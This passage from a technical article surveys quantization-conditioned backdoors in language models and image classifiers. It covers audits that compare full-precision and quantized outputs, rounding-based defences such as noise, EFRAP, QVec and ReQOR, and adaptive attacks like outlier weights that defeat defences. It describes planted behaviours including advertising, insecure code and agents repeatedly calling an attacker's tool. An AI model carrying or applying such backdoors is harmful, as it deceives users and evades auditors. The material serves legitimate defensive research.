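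If so, the remedy is easy. The auditor can write the quantized weights out at full precision and run the detector on those. For a quantization-conditioned backdoor, this produces a full-precision model in which the backdoor is active. Pandey and Ye's own first recommendation, to run detectors before quantization, suits ordinary backdoors but would fail here, since the repair leaves nothing to find at full precision. (They also advise testing the exact configuration that users will run.)

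The experiment covers one simple attack on one type of image classifier, and Pandey and Ye report only whether each detector fired. A language model has no short list of classes to search through, so even a detector that handles rounding correctly would need adapting.

### The same prompts at two precisions

Liu and Yan conclude that auditors should look for these attacks mainly in the model's behaviour. An auditor runs the same prompts through the released model at full precision and under every quantizer that users are likely to choose, then investigates any difference in the outputs. Dardini and colleagues recommend much the same, and say that testing the quantized models would have exposed the planted behaviour in all their experiments.

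That claim depends on the auditor checking the right thing. Most people would have attributed the drop in NLLB-200's BLEU score after quantization to lost precision. Dardini and colleagues list designing and validating a detector as future work.

The number of prompts the auditor needs depends on how often the behaviour appears on ordinary inputs. If it appears with probability p, the chance of not seeing it in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to attacks described earlier. The figures for AgentQ come from Liu and Yan's tests without the secret phrase, across six models and three quantizers.

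| Behaviour after quantization | Share of ordinary prompts | Prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising, Gemma-2b under LLM.int8() | 74.5% | 3 |
| Refusals, Phi-2 under LLM.int8() | 24.9% | 11 |
| Marker in a tool call, AgentQ | about 9% | 32 |
| A hypothetical rare behaviour | 1% | 299 |
| Call to the attacker's tool, AgentQ | 0% | no number is enough |

For attacks without a trigger, a few dozen prompts would usually be enough to elicit the behaviour. The third row is also encouraging, because the behaviour appeared without the phrase that the attacker meant it to require. But a tester may see a behaviour without recognising it. An advertisement for a restaurant is easy to notice in an answer about tax law, while finding a security hole in otherwise normal code may require an automated analyser.

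### Harmless divergence

The auditor can't flag every answer that changes. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) reports that outputs diverged on 59 of 100 prompts when only the floating-point format changed, although the model always chose its most probable next token. The divergence began where the top two candidate tokens had nearly equal scores, so a tiny numerical difference could swap them. One swap then usually changed the rest of the text. In 24 of the 59 cases, the answers differed in length, by up to 236 tokens.

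A better measure gives both versions the same preceding text and compares their probabilities for the next token. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL = Σ p(v) · log(p(v) / q(v)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the full-precision and quantized models assign to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree completely. Because the preceding text is fixed, an early disagreement no longer affects everything after it.

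Even this measure has peaks in harmless models. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) found that full-precision and quantized models solving mathematics problems diverged most at words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which open a new line of reasoning. An auditor who investigated only the largest disagreements would find many of these words.

Averages have the opposite weakness, since they hide rare events. Suppose each answer has 200 tokens, and one answer in a thousand contains a single token with a divergence of 5. That token adds only 0.000025 to the average. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), which covers some 800 compressed configurations, the divergence ranges of all the compression methods overlapped between 0.03 and 0.20. A rare backdoor's effect would be too small to notice among averages of that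 size, so the auditor also has to look at individual prompts or groups of similar ones.

The software can also miscalculate the KL divergence. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tested PyTorch's standard function on six quantized versions of a small Qwen model and found it least reliable for the versions closest to the original. When the function compared two ways of running the same unquantized model, its result was off by more than 600% in 32-bit and float16 arithmetic. Calculating from the model's raw scores kept the error below 0.05%. These errors matter most at 8 bits, where an auditor would expect small differences and might mistake a numerical error for a finding.

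### The base model as a control

The base model helps to separate harmless divergence from a planted behaviour. If A is the rate of some behaviour, the auditor can compute

[A(Q(W)) − A(W)] − [A(Q(W₀)) − A(W₀)],

which is the release's change under quantization minus the base's change under the same quantizer. In the 2025 k-quant experiments, 2-bit quantization reduced the share of secure code by about 77 points in the Llama-3.1-8B attacked for all nine formats and by 24.5 points in the original. That leaves some 52 points for the auditor to worry about.

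Benign fine-tuning can also make a model more fragile under rounding, so an excess over the base model is a reason to investigate, not proof of an attack. In the two political models, the repair itself had added to the measured shift. A paired comparison measures the gap between two versions but doesn't show which one is abnormal. Comparing each with the base would help identify it.

### Matching the test to the deployment

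The test has to reproduce the conditions in which people will use the model, starting with the quantizer. The 8-bit attack on NLLB-200 nearly disappeared under FP4, so an auditor who tested with FP4 would probably have cleared the model. For GGUF, testing the converted file itself is safest.

The results also depend on the surrounding software, including the list of available tools. Liu and Yan gave an agent a list that included the attacker's tool and asked for a summary of facts about Mars. In all ten runs, the NF4 version searched the web once, then called the attacker's tool repeatedly until it reached a preset limit. The 16-bit version searched, wrote its summary and stopped.

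An auditor who restricts the format of a model's output can miss an attack that would still work for users who don't apply the restriction. In a test of an earlier method adapted to agents, software that forced the quantized model to produce valid tool calls reduced the success rate of the extra-call attack from 100% to zero. It had no effect on the attack that hides a marker inside a legitimate call.

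The comparison requires relatively little computation. With 300 prompts and 200 tokens per answer, each precision requires generating 60,000 tokens. Testing full precision, three load-time quantizers and nine k-quant formats would take 13 runs and 780,000 tokens, which a single data-centre graphics processor could easily handle. Memory is a bigger obstacle, since the full-precision version may not fit on the auditor's hardware. The third parties who convert models to GGUF are better placed to run the comparison because they already have both versions.

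### Triggers that nobody thought to try

If a backdoor responds only to a secret phrase, comparing the model with its base model won't reveal it unless the auditor happens to use that phrase. More benchmark prompts of the same kind would never have revealed AgentQ's calls to the attacker's tool.

A search would only have to find something close to the phrase, though, because the attack also works with variations of it. With the original wording, the tool-selection attack on a small NF4 model succeeded 90% of the time. Changing the capitals or punctuation, or paraphrasing the core words, made almost no difference. Moving the phrase elsewhere in the prompt reduced the rate to 81%, and rewording the whole sentence around it reduced the rate to 79%.

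Methods that reconstruct triggers normally need a guess about the output the attacker wants. An auditor with both the full-precision and quantized versions of the model could instead search for the inputs on which they disagree most. Liu and Yan expect behavioural comparison to work best when combined with a trigger search, but they did not test the combination. The number of possible phrases is enormous, and inputs on which the versions diverge sharply for harmless reasons would produce many false leads.

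The comparison also misses any backdoor that works equally well at both precisions, because the two versions then behave the same way. An auditor who wants to rule out conventional backdoors has to test the quantized model for them separately.

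## Defences that change how weights are rounded

A defender who has the full-precision weights can try to remove a backdoor without first detecting it, knowing its trigger or guessing what it does. The malicious behaviour depends on one particular set of quantized values, which the attacker fixed before making the full-precision model harmless so that it would pass inspection. If enough weights round to different values, users no longer run the model the attacker trained. The defender can also use the harmless full-precision model as an example of how the quantized model should behave.

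The difficulty is to change enough codes to break the backdoor without damaging the model's abilities.

### Random noise before quantization

The simplest method adds a small random number, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, to every weight and then quantizes as usual. The team that first attacked language models through quantization, in 2024, tested this defence on the Phi-2 model they had trained to write insecure code. The table gives percentages of secure code and scores on the HumanEval programming test.

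| σ | Secure code, full precision | Secure code, LLM.int8() | HumanEval, LLM.int8() |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.0 | 18.5 | 43.6 |
| 0.0001 | 97.9 | 32.6 | 47.0 |
| 0.001 | 98.4 | 97.5 | 47.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.8 | 98.8 | 13.8 |

Noise of 0.001 removed the attack without lowering the programming test score. Noise of 0.01 left a model that could hardly program, so its high security score is weak evidence that the defence worked. In the 2025 experiments on k-quants, noise worked about as well, and 0.001 was again a good level for Qwen2.5-3B.

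The width of the rounding intervals helps explain these results. When σ is much smaller than the step s, the share of codes that change is roughly the average size of the noise divided by the step, or 0.8 · σ/s. The table applies this approximation to the average interval widths on Qwen2.5-3B, except in the one case where the noise exceeds the step, which uses a fuller calculation.

| σ | Codes changed, LLM.int8() | Codes changed, NF4 |
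|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 12% | 1% |
| 0.001 | about 75% | 11% |

A 4-bit model therefore needs about ten times as much noise as an 8-bit one for the same disruption. The estimate also suggests that noise of 0.001 does so little harm because it is smaller than the change from rounding to NF4. That rounding moves a weight by about 0.002, which most models tolerate, whereas noise of 0.01 is five times as large.

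The neuron with 100 inputs shows why new codes restore good behaviour instead of producing nonsense. Its repaired weights were all 0.051, and ordinary rounding raised each to 0.1, bringing the sum to 10. With noise of 0.05, half a rounding step, about half the weights round to 0.1 and most of the others to 0. The quantized weights then average 0.051, and the sum is about 5.1, give or take 0.6, well below the threshold of 7. The noise makes some rounding errors positive and others negative, so they largely cancel and the quantized neuron behaves like the repaired one.

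The right level of noise varies from model to model. Yang and colleagues tried the same three levels on image classifiers carrying a version of the 2024 attack. At 8 bits, noise of 0.001 reduced the attack success rate to 5.8% on a MobileNetV2 trained on CIFAR-10, but only to 28.0% on a ResNet-18 trained on Tiny ImageNet. Noise of 0.01 cut the accuracy of another MobileNetV2 from 49.7% to 1.3%. On a 4-bit ResNet-18 with the backdoor that Hong and colleagues designed, the attack still succeeded at least 96% of the time at all three levels.

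A defender who knows nothing about the attack could choose the largest amount of noise that leaves ordinary test scores intact. This rule would have worked for Phi-2 but failed for the 4-bit ResNet-18, which kept 92.9% accuracy and nearly all of its backdoor under noise of 0.001.

### EFRAP: choosing the farther value

Noise changes codes at random, whereas EFRAP, the method proposed in *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024), selects which weights to round away from their nearest value. It removes a backdoor by controlling rounding directions, which is also how the tampered quantizer QuRA plants one.

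Li and colleagues began with an experiment on a ResNet-18 carrying Ma and colleagues' backdoor. They sorted the weights by rounding error and rounded those with the largest errors in the opposite direction. At 8 bits, reversing 10% of the weights brought the attack success rate close to zero, with a smaller effect on accuracy. Reversing the weights with the smallest errors had less effect. Li and colleagues reason that a large rounding error gives an attacker more room to hide a backdoor. Reversing these weights also adds the least error, because a weight almost midway between two values is nearly as close to one as to the other.

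At 4 bits the same trick damaged accuracy badly, since some of those weights also matter for ordinary images. EFRAP therefore balances the two concerns:

1. Record each weight's normal rounding direction and its rounding error E.
2. Give each weight a number C between 0 and 1, where 0 means rounding down and 1 means rounding up.
3. Working through the network one layer at a time, adjust C to minimise the sum below.
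4. Round each C to 0 or 1 and quantize the weights in those directions.

Σ E · D(C, reversed direction) + ‖WX − ŴX‖² + Σ (1 − 4(C − ½)²)

The first term uses D to measure disagreement. It favours reversing a weight's rounding, and does so more strongly when the rounding error is large. The second term keeps the layer's output on ordinary data X close to the original. The third pushes each C towards 0 or 1. The method needs about 1% of the training images, without labels, and takes about seven minutes for a ResNet-18 on one consumer graphics card.

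Li and colleagues tested EFRAP against three attacks at two bit widths on two image sets. In all 12 cases, the attack success rate fell from at least 96% to below 5%, and accuracy was higher than in the undefended quantized model. Li and colleagues suggest that accuracy was higher because the backdoor had been using some of the quantized model's limited capacity.

The second term was essential. Against Ma and colleagues' attack at 4 bits, the first term alone reduced the attack success rate to 5.7% but left accuracy at 51.5%. Adding the second term lowered the attack success rate to 1.7% and raised accuracy to 84.4%.

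Ordinary fine-tuning was much less reliable. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the full-precision model on 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 images before 8-bit quantization. This reduced the success rate of Hong and colleagues' backdoor from 99.2% to 3.1%, but the success rate of Ma and colleagues' backdoor stayed at 99.0%.

### Correcting each layer's output

EFRAP has to replace the normal rounding step. Largely the same team proposed layer-wise activation correction, which works after any quantizer has finished. In *Purifying Quantization-conditioned Backdoors via Layer-wise Activation Correction with Distribution Approximation*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2024) first looked for the neurons the backdoor depends on by removing neurons one at a time and measuring how much worse the model became at the attacker's task. The outputs of the most important neurons drifted noticeably after quantization, even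 on harmless images, and drifted more on images with the trigger. The outputs of unimportant neurons hardly drifted.

The correction goes through the network in order. For each layer, it feeds the same inputs I to the full-precision and quantized versions, then adjusts the quantized layer's underlying weights V to minimise

‖W·I − Q(V)·I‖.

This pulls the outputs back to those of the harmless full-precision model. The method uses no labels, so a few poisoned images among the defender's data do no damage. In Li and colleagues' tests, the poisoned images even made the correction more stable.

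An optional step imitates that benefit when the defender has only clean images. Many image classifiers use batch normalisation, which stores the average and spread of each layer's values during training. The attacker trained on images with the trigger, so these stored statistics contain some trace of them. The defender slightly adjusts the clean images until they produce statistics that match the stored ones. In one test at 8 bits, this reduced the attack success rate only from 2.2% to 1.6%, but the variation between runs fell from 1.8 percentage points to 0.2.

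On the same 12 cases as EFRAP, the correction left an attack success rate of at most 2.1%. It also worked on image models without batch normalisation, where the defender has to skip the optional step. Neither method was tested on language models in the original work. Seo and colleagues point out that both methods assume a fixed input, while a language model generates one token at a time and small discrepancies accumulate.

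### QVec: moving weights against the shift

Yang and colleagues designed QVec for language models as well as image classifiers. It needs no gradients and no retraining:

1. Quantize the model and compute the quantization shift δ = Q(W) − W.
2. For several values of α, compute W′ = W − αδ and quantize W′.
3. Keep each α for which both W′ and Q(W′) retain a set share, such as 95% or 98%, of their original scores on ordinary tests.
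4. Among those, choose the α with the lowest attack success rate. If none qualifies, leave the model alone.

Yang and colleagues describe δ as a "malicious task vector", a direction in weight space that adds the attacker's behaviour. They describe QVec as subtracting part of that vector. This explanation must be incomplete, because subtracting 30% of the shift would achieve little if the second quantization added the full shift back.

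A short derivation, which is not the explanation Yang and colleagues give, shows what else happens. Suppose the allowed values are evenly spaced with step s, and a weight lies at a distance u from its rounded value, so w = ŵ + u and δ = −u. Then

w − αδ = ŵ + (1 + α) · u.

QVec pushes every weight farther from the value it had rounded to. The weight changes code if its new distance exceeds half a step, which means

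|u| > s / (2(1 + α)).

With α = 0.3, this applies to every weight that started more than 0.385 of a step from its rounded value. If weights are spread evenly within their intervals, that is a fraction α/(1 + α) of them, or about 23%. The grid stays the same because the largest weight in each block is not shifted.

In the example block, 0.12 lies 0.4 of a step from its rounded value of 0.20. QVec moves it to 0.096, which rounds to 0. The weights −0.45 and 0.27 move to −0.465 and 0.291 but still round to the same values.

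So QVec reverses the rounding of the weights with the largest errors, the same ones that EFRAP favours, but without checking the effect on each layer's output. Every reversed weight moves a full step against its original shift. Adding up these moves under the same assumptions, the share of the original shift that remains along its own direction is

3/(1 + α)² − 2.

This is 1 without a correction, 0 at α = 0.22 and −0.22 at α = 0.3, so the shift disappears at about 0.22 and reverses slightly beyond it. That fits the range of 0.2 to 0.4 that Yang and colleagues found to work best. The reversal may also explain why, after QVec, the FP4 version of StarCoder-1B wrote secure code 90.0% of the time, compared with 76.8% for the attacked model at full precision.

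The defence also makes the quantized model less accurate. By the same calculation, the mean squared rounding error at α = 0.3 is about 32% higher than with ordinary rounding.

A more serious problem is that step 4 selects α by the attack success rate, which the defender can't measure, because Yang and colleagues assume that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's objective. The defender can then choose α only by the limits on ordinary test scores, and α = 0 satisfies those too. The published results therefore show how QVec performs with information that its intended user lacks.

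### Noise and QVec on the same attacks

Yang and colleagues compared QVec with noise of 0.001 on two small language models. The first two behaviours were tested on Gemma-2B, where lower percentages are better for the defender, and the third was tested on StarCoder-1B, where higher percentages are better.

| Behaviour and quantizer | Attacked | With noise | With QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising, LLM.int8() | 92.9 | 2.73 | 0.07 |
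| Advertising, FP4 | 80.4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Refusals, LLM.int8() | 25.9 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Refusals, FP4 | 60.7 | 3.73 | 10.3 |
| Refusals, NF4 | 39.5 | 7.07 | 6.87 |
| Secure code, LLM.int8() | 2.7 | 48.4 | 77.0 |
| Secure code, NF4 | 4.7 | 63.9 | 88.8 |

QVec did better on insecure code, while noise did clearly better on refusals under FP4. The comparison was tilted towards QVec, because α could vary from case to case while the noise level was fixed. The StarCoder-1B figures also understate how well noise worked. Under LLM.int8(), the attacked model wrote secure code only 49% of the time even at full precision, and noise brought the quantized model nearly back to that rate.

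Both defences lowered the model's score on the MMLU knowledge test. For the advertising attack under NF4, the score fell from 38.9 to 30.7 with noise and to 31.9 with QVec.

On image classifiers, the ranking of the defences varies from case to case. The table gives the attack success rates that remained in some of Yang and colleagues' tests. The results for added noise use the noise level that worked best, and QVec was limited to a 2% loss of accuracy.

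| Classifier, images and attack | Bits | Undefended | Noise | EFRAP | Layer-wise correction | QVec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Hong | 8 | 98.2 | 25.6 | 23.9 | 9.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10, Hong | 4 | 97.5 | 97.3 | under 1 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| VGG13, CIFAR-10, Hong | 8 | 96.6 | 46.9 | 47.5 | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-10, Hong | 4 | 97.9 | 93.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 14.3 |
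| MobileNetV2, Tiny ImageNet, 2024 method | 4 | 98.2 | 25.1 | 38.6 | 36.7 | 1.7 |

EFRAP left 23.9% of the attack in the first row, but its designers reported 1.0% for the same attack, network, images and bit width. Each team trained its own attacked models, and that alone seems to change the result a great deal. So a defence that works on one attacked model may work much less well on another, even when the attack has the same name.

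### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects a particular defence can prepare for it. EFRAP, layer-wise correction and QVec were each tested against such an attacker by their own designers.

In a test of EFRAP, the attacker trained the backdoor to survive when every weight is rounded in the opposite direction from usual. The attack succeeded 98.6% of the time under that rounding, but only 1.7% of the time against EFRAP, which reverses the rounding of only some weights. An attacker who simulated EFRAP's actual rounding choices during training would provide a harder test.

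The attacker tried to evade layer-wise correction by penalising any difference between the full-precision and quantized models' outputs, so that there would be little drift left to correct. The backdoor worked 99.6% of the time without the defence and 1.7% with it. Li and colleagues attribute the defence's success to the optional step that imitates triggered images. That step relies on batch normalisation, which language models don't use, so their explanation gives no reason to expect the defence to work on language models.

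For QVec, the attacker planted very large weights, close to 10, to stretch the quantization grid. The table gives the results in percent, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Images and bits | Original attack | Adapted attack | Adapted attack after QVec |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8 bits | 98.2 (90.2) | 91.9 (61.2) | 8.0 (59.0) |
| CIFAR-10, 4 bits | 97.5 (92.7) | 50.1 (53.1) | 20.3 (48.1) |
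| Tiny ImageNet, 8 bits | 99.7 (60.3) | 96.3 (47.8) | 5.5 (39.7) |

On Gemma-2B, QVec reduced the share of answers containing advertising from 89.7% to 0.33%. Yang and colleagues conclude that QVec withstands a reasonably strong attacker who knows about it.

That conclusion is too generous. The adapted image classifiers lost so much accuracy that few people would have used them. In the language-model test, the researchers used extra code to force large values into the model's activations while it ran, which an attacker who publishes only weights can't do. They also gave the 8-bit step as 10/7, or 1.43, which is the step of a 4-bit grid with seven values on each side of zero. An 8-bit grid has 127 values on each side, so its step would be 10/127, or 0.08.

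### Defences against the outlier attack

The outlier attack in *Widening the Gap* is an earlier, better-designed attack that uses large weights to make the other weights in a block round to zero. The model still works well at both precisions. In November 2026, Seo and colleagues tested several defences against this attack and the three main attacks that use rounding intervals.

Seo and colleagues' comparison also includes FlipGuard and QuantGuard, both from 2026, and their own method, ReQOR. FlipGuard modifies the weights with the largest rounding errors. QuantGuard learns rounding directions from 1,000 harmless examples, much as EFRAP does. ReQOR leaves the codes unchanged and applies the output-direction correction described in the previous section, usually along more than one direction. It computes the correction from 50 harmless prompts and stores it beside each layer.

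For the interval attacks, the table shows the worst of 36 combinations of model, attack and behaviour, each averaged over LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4. The change in MMLU is relative to the undefended quantized model and covers four models. The last column is an average over eight configurations. All rates are percentages.

| Defence | Worst remaining success, interval attacks | Change in MMLU, points | Remaining success, outlier attack |
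|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 47.6 | +0.5 to +2.7 | – |
| Noise, 0.001 | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| QVec, α = 0.3 | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| FlipGuard | 33.1 | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| QuantGuard | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
| ReQOR, 32 directions | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

Most of these methods work against the interval attacks. QVec suppressed them with a fixed α, so a defender may not need to know the attack success rate to choose α, but it reduced the model's ability more than any other method. QuantGuard left an attack success rate of 63% in one combination and less than 4% in every other. Noise of 0.001 worked surprisingly well for such a simple method.

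Noise, QVec and QuantGuard barely helped against the outlier attack. The example block suggests why. When its largest weight was 3.00, the step was 1.00, and the weights 0.12, −0.45 and 0.27 all rounded to zero. They still do after noise of 0.001 is added. QVec moves 0.12 to 0.156 and 0.27 to 0.351, which still round to zero, and moves −0.45 to −0.585, which rounds to −1, more than twice its proper size. No choice of rounding direction can do better, because the stretched grid has no values near the ones the defender needs. Seo and colleagues give a similar reason for QuantGuard's failure. ReQOR succeeds because its correction isn't tied to the grid.

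The stronger version of ReQOR raised the models' average memory use from 2.81 to 4.90 gigabytes. The same models took 9.74 gigabytes at 32 bits, so they would need about 4.87 at 16 bits. A user with enough memory for the stronger version could therefore skip quantization and leave the backdoor dormant. The version with 32 directions is the practical choice because it needs only 2.90 gigabytes, although it leaves about 7% of the outlier attack.

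ReQOR has not been tested against an attacker who hides the difference on harmless prompts. The adapted attack on layer-wise correction used a similar approach on image classifiers and failed, but nobody seems to have repeated it on a language model.

### What rounding defences leave out

All these methods restore the full-precision model's behaviour, so they can't remove a backdoor that is already active in that model. *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense* (2026), which proposes a method for image classifiers, notes that defences built for quantization-conditioned backdoors are hard to extend to ordinary ones. Yang and colleagues also exclude tampered quantizers, since QVec relies on the quantizer to measure δ.

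The defender also needs the full-precision weights. Someone who downloads only a GGUF file can't add noise before quantization, because the weights in the file are already quantized. The person who converts the weights can add it, but would have to publish the altered weights or the random seed so that others could reproduce the file and check it for tampering.

Safety patching methods such as *Q-resafe* (2025) instead restore the quantized model's own safety training. This suits attacks that make a model comply with harmful requests. It is less obviously useful against insecure code or against advertisements, which Phi-3-mini's safety training did not prevent.

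### What signing and hub checks cover

Sites that distribute models are well placed to test quantized versions, and the 2024 work on language models urged them to do so.

Since then, most progress has been in verifying that files are authentic. Liu and Tsai describe two signing systems, Sigstore Model Signing and the one NVIDIA uses for its NGC catalogue. Both sign fingerprints of the released files, so a user can confirm who published the files and that nobody has altered them since. But a signature on full-precision weights doesn't cover a GGUF file that a third party made from them.

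Newer proposals record more of the quantization process. One draft standard for model records includes fingerprints of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization program, and a permitted error for each layer. The error limits would detect a crude change to the quantized file but not a quantization-conditioned backdoor, because an unaltered quantization program produces the backdoor with rounding errors of the usual size.

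None of these checks runs the quantized model. To find such backdoors, a hub would have to convert each full-precision upload to the formats people use and compare the model's behaviour before and after conversion.
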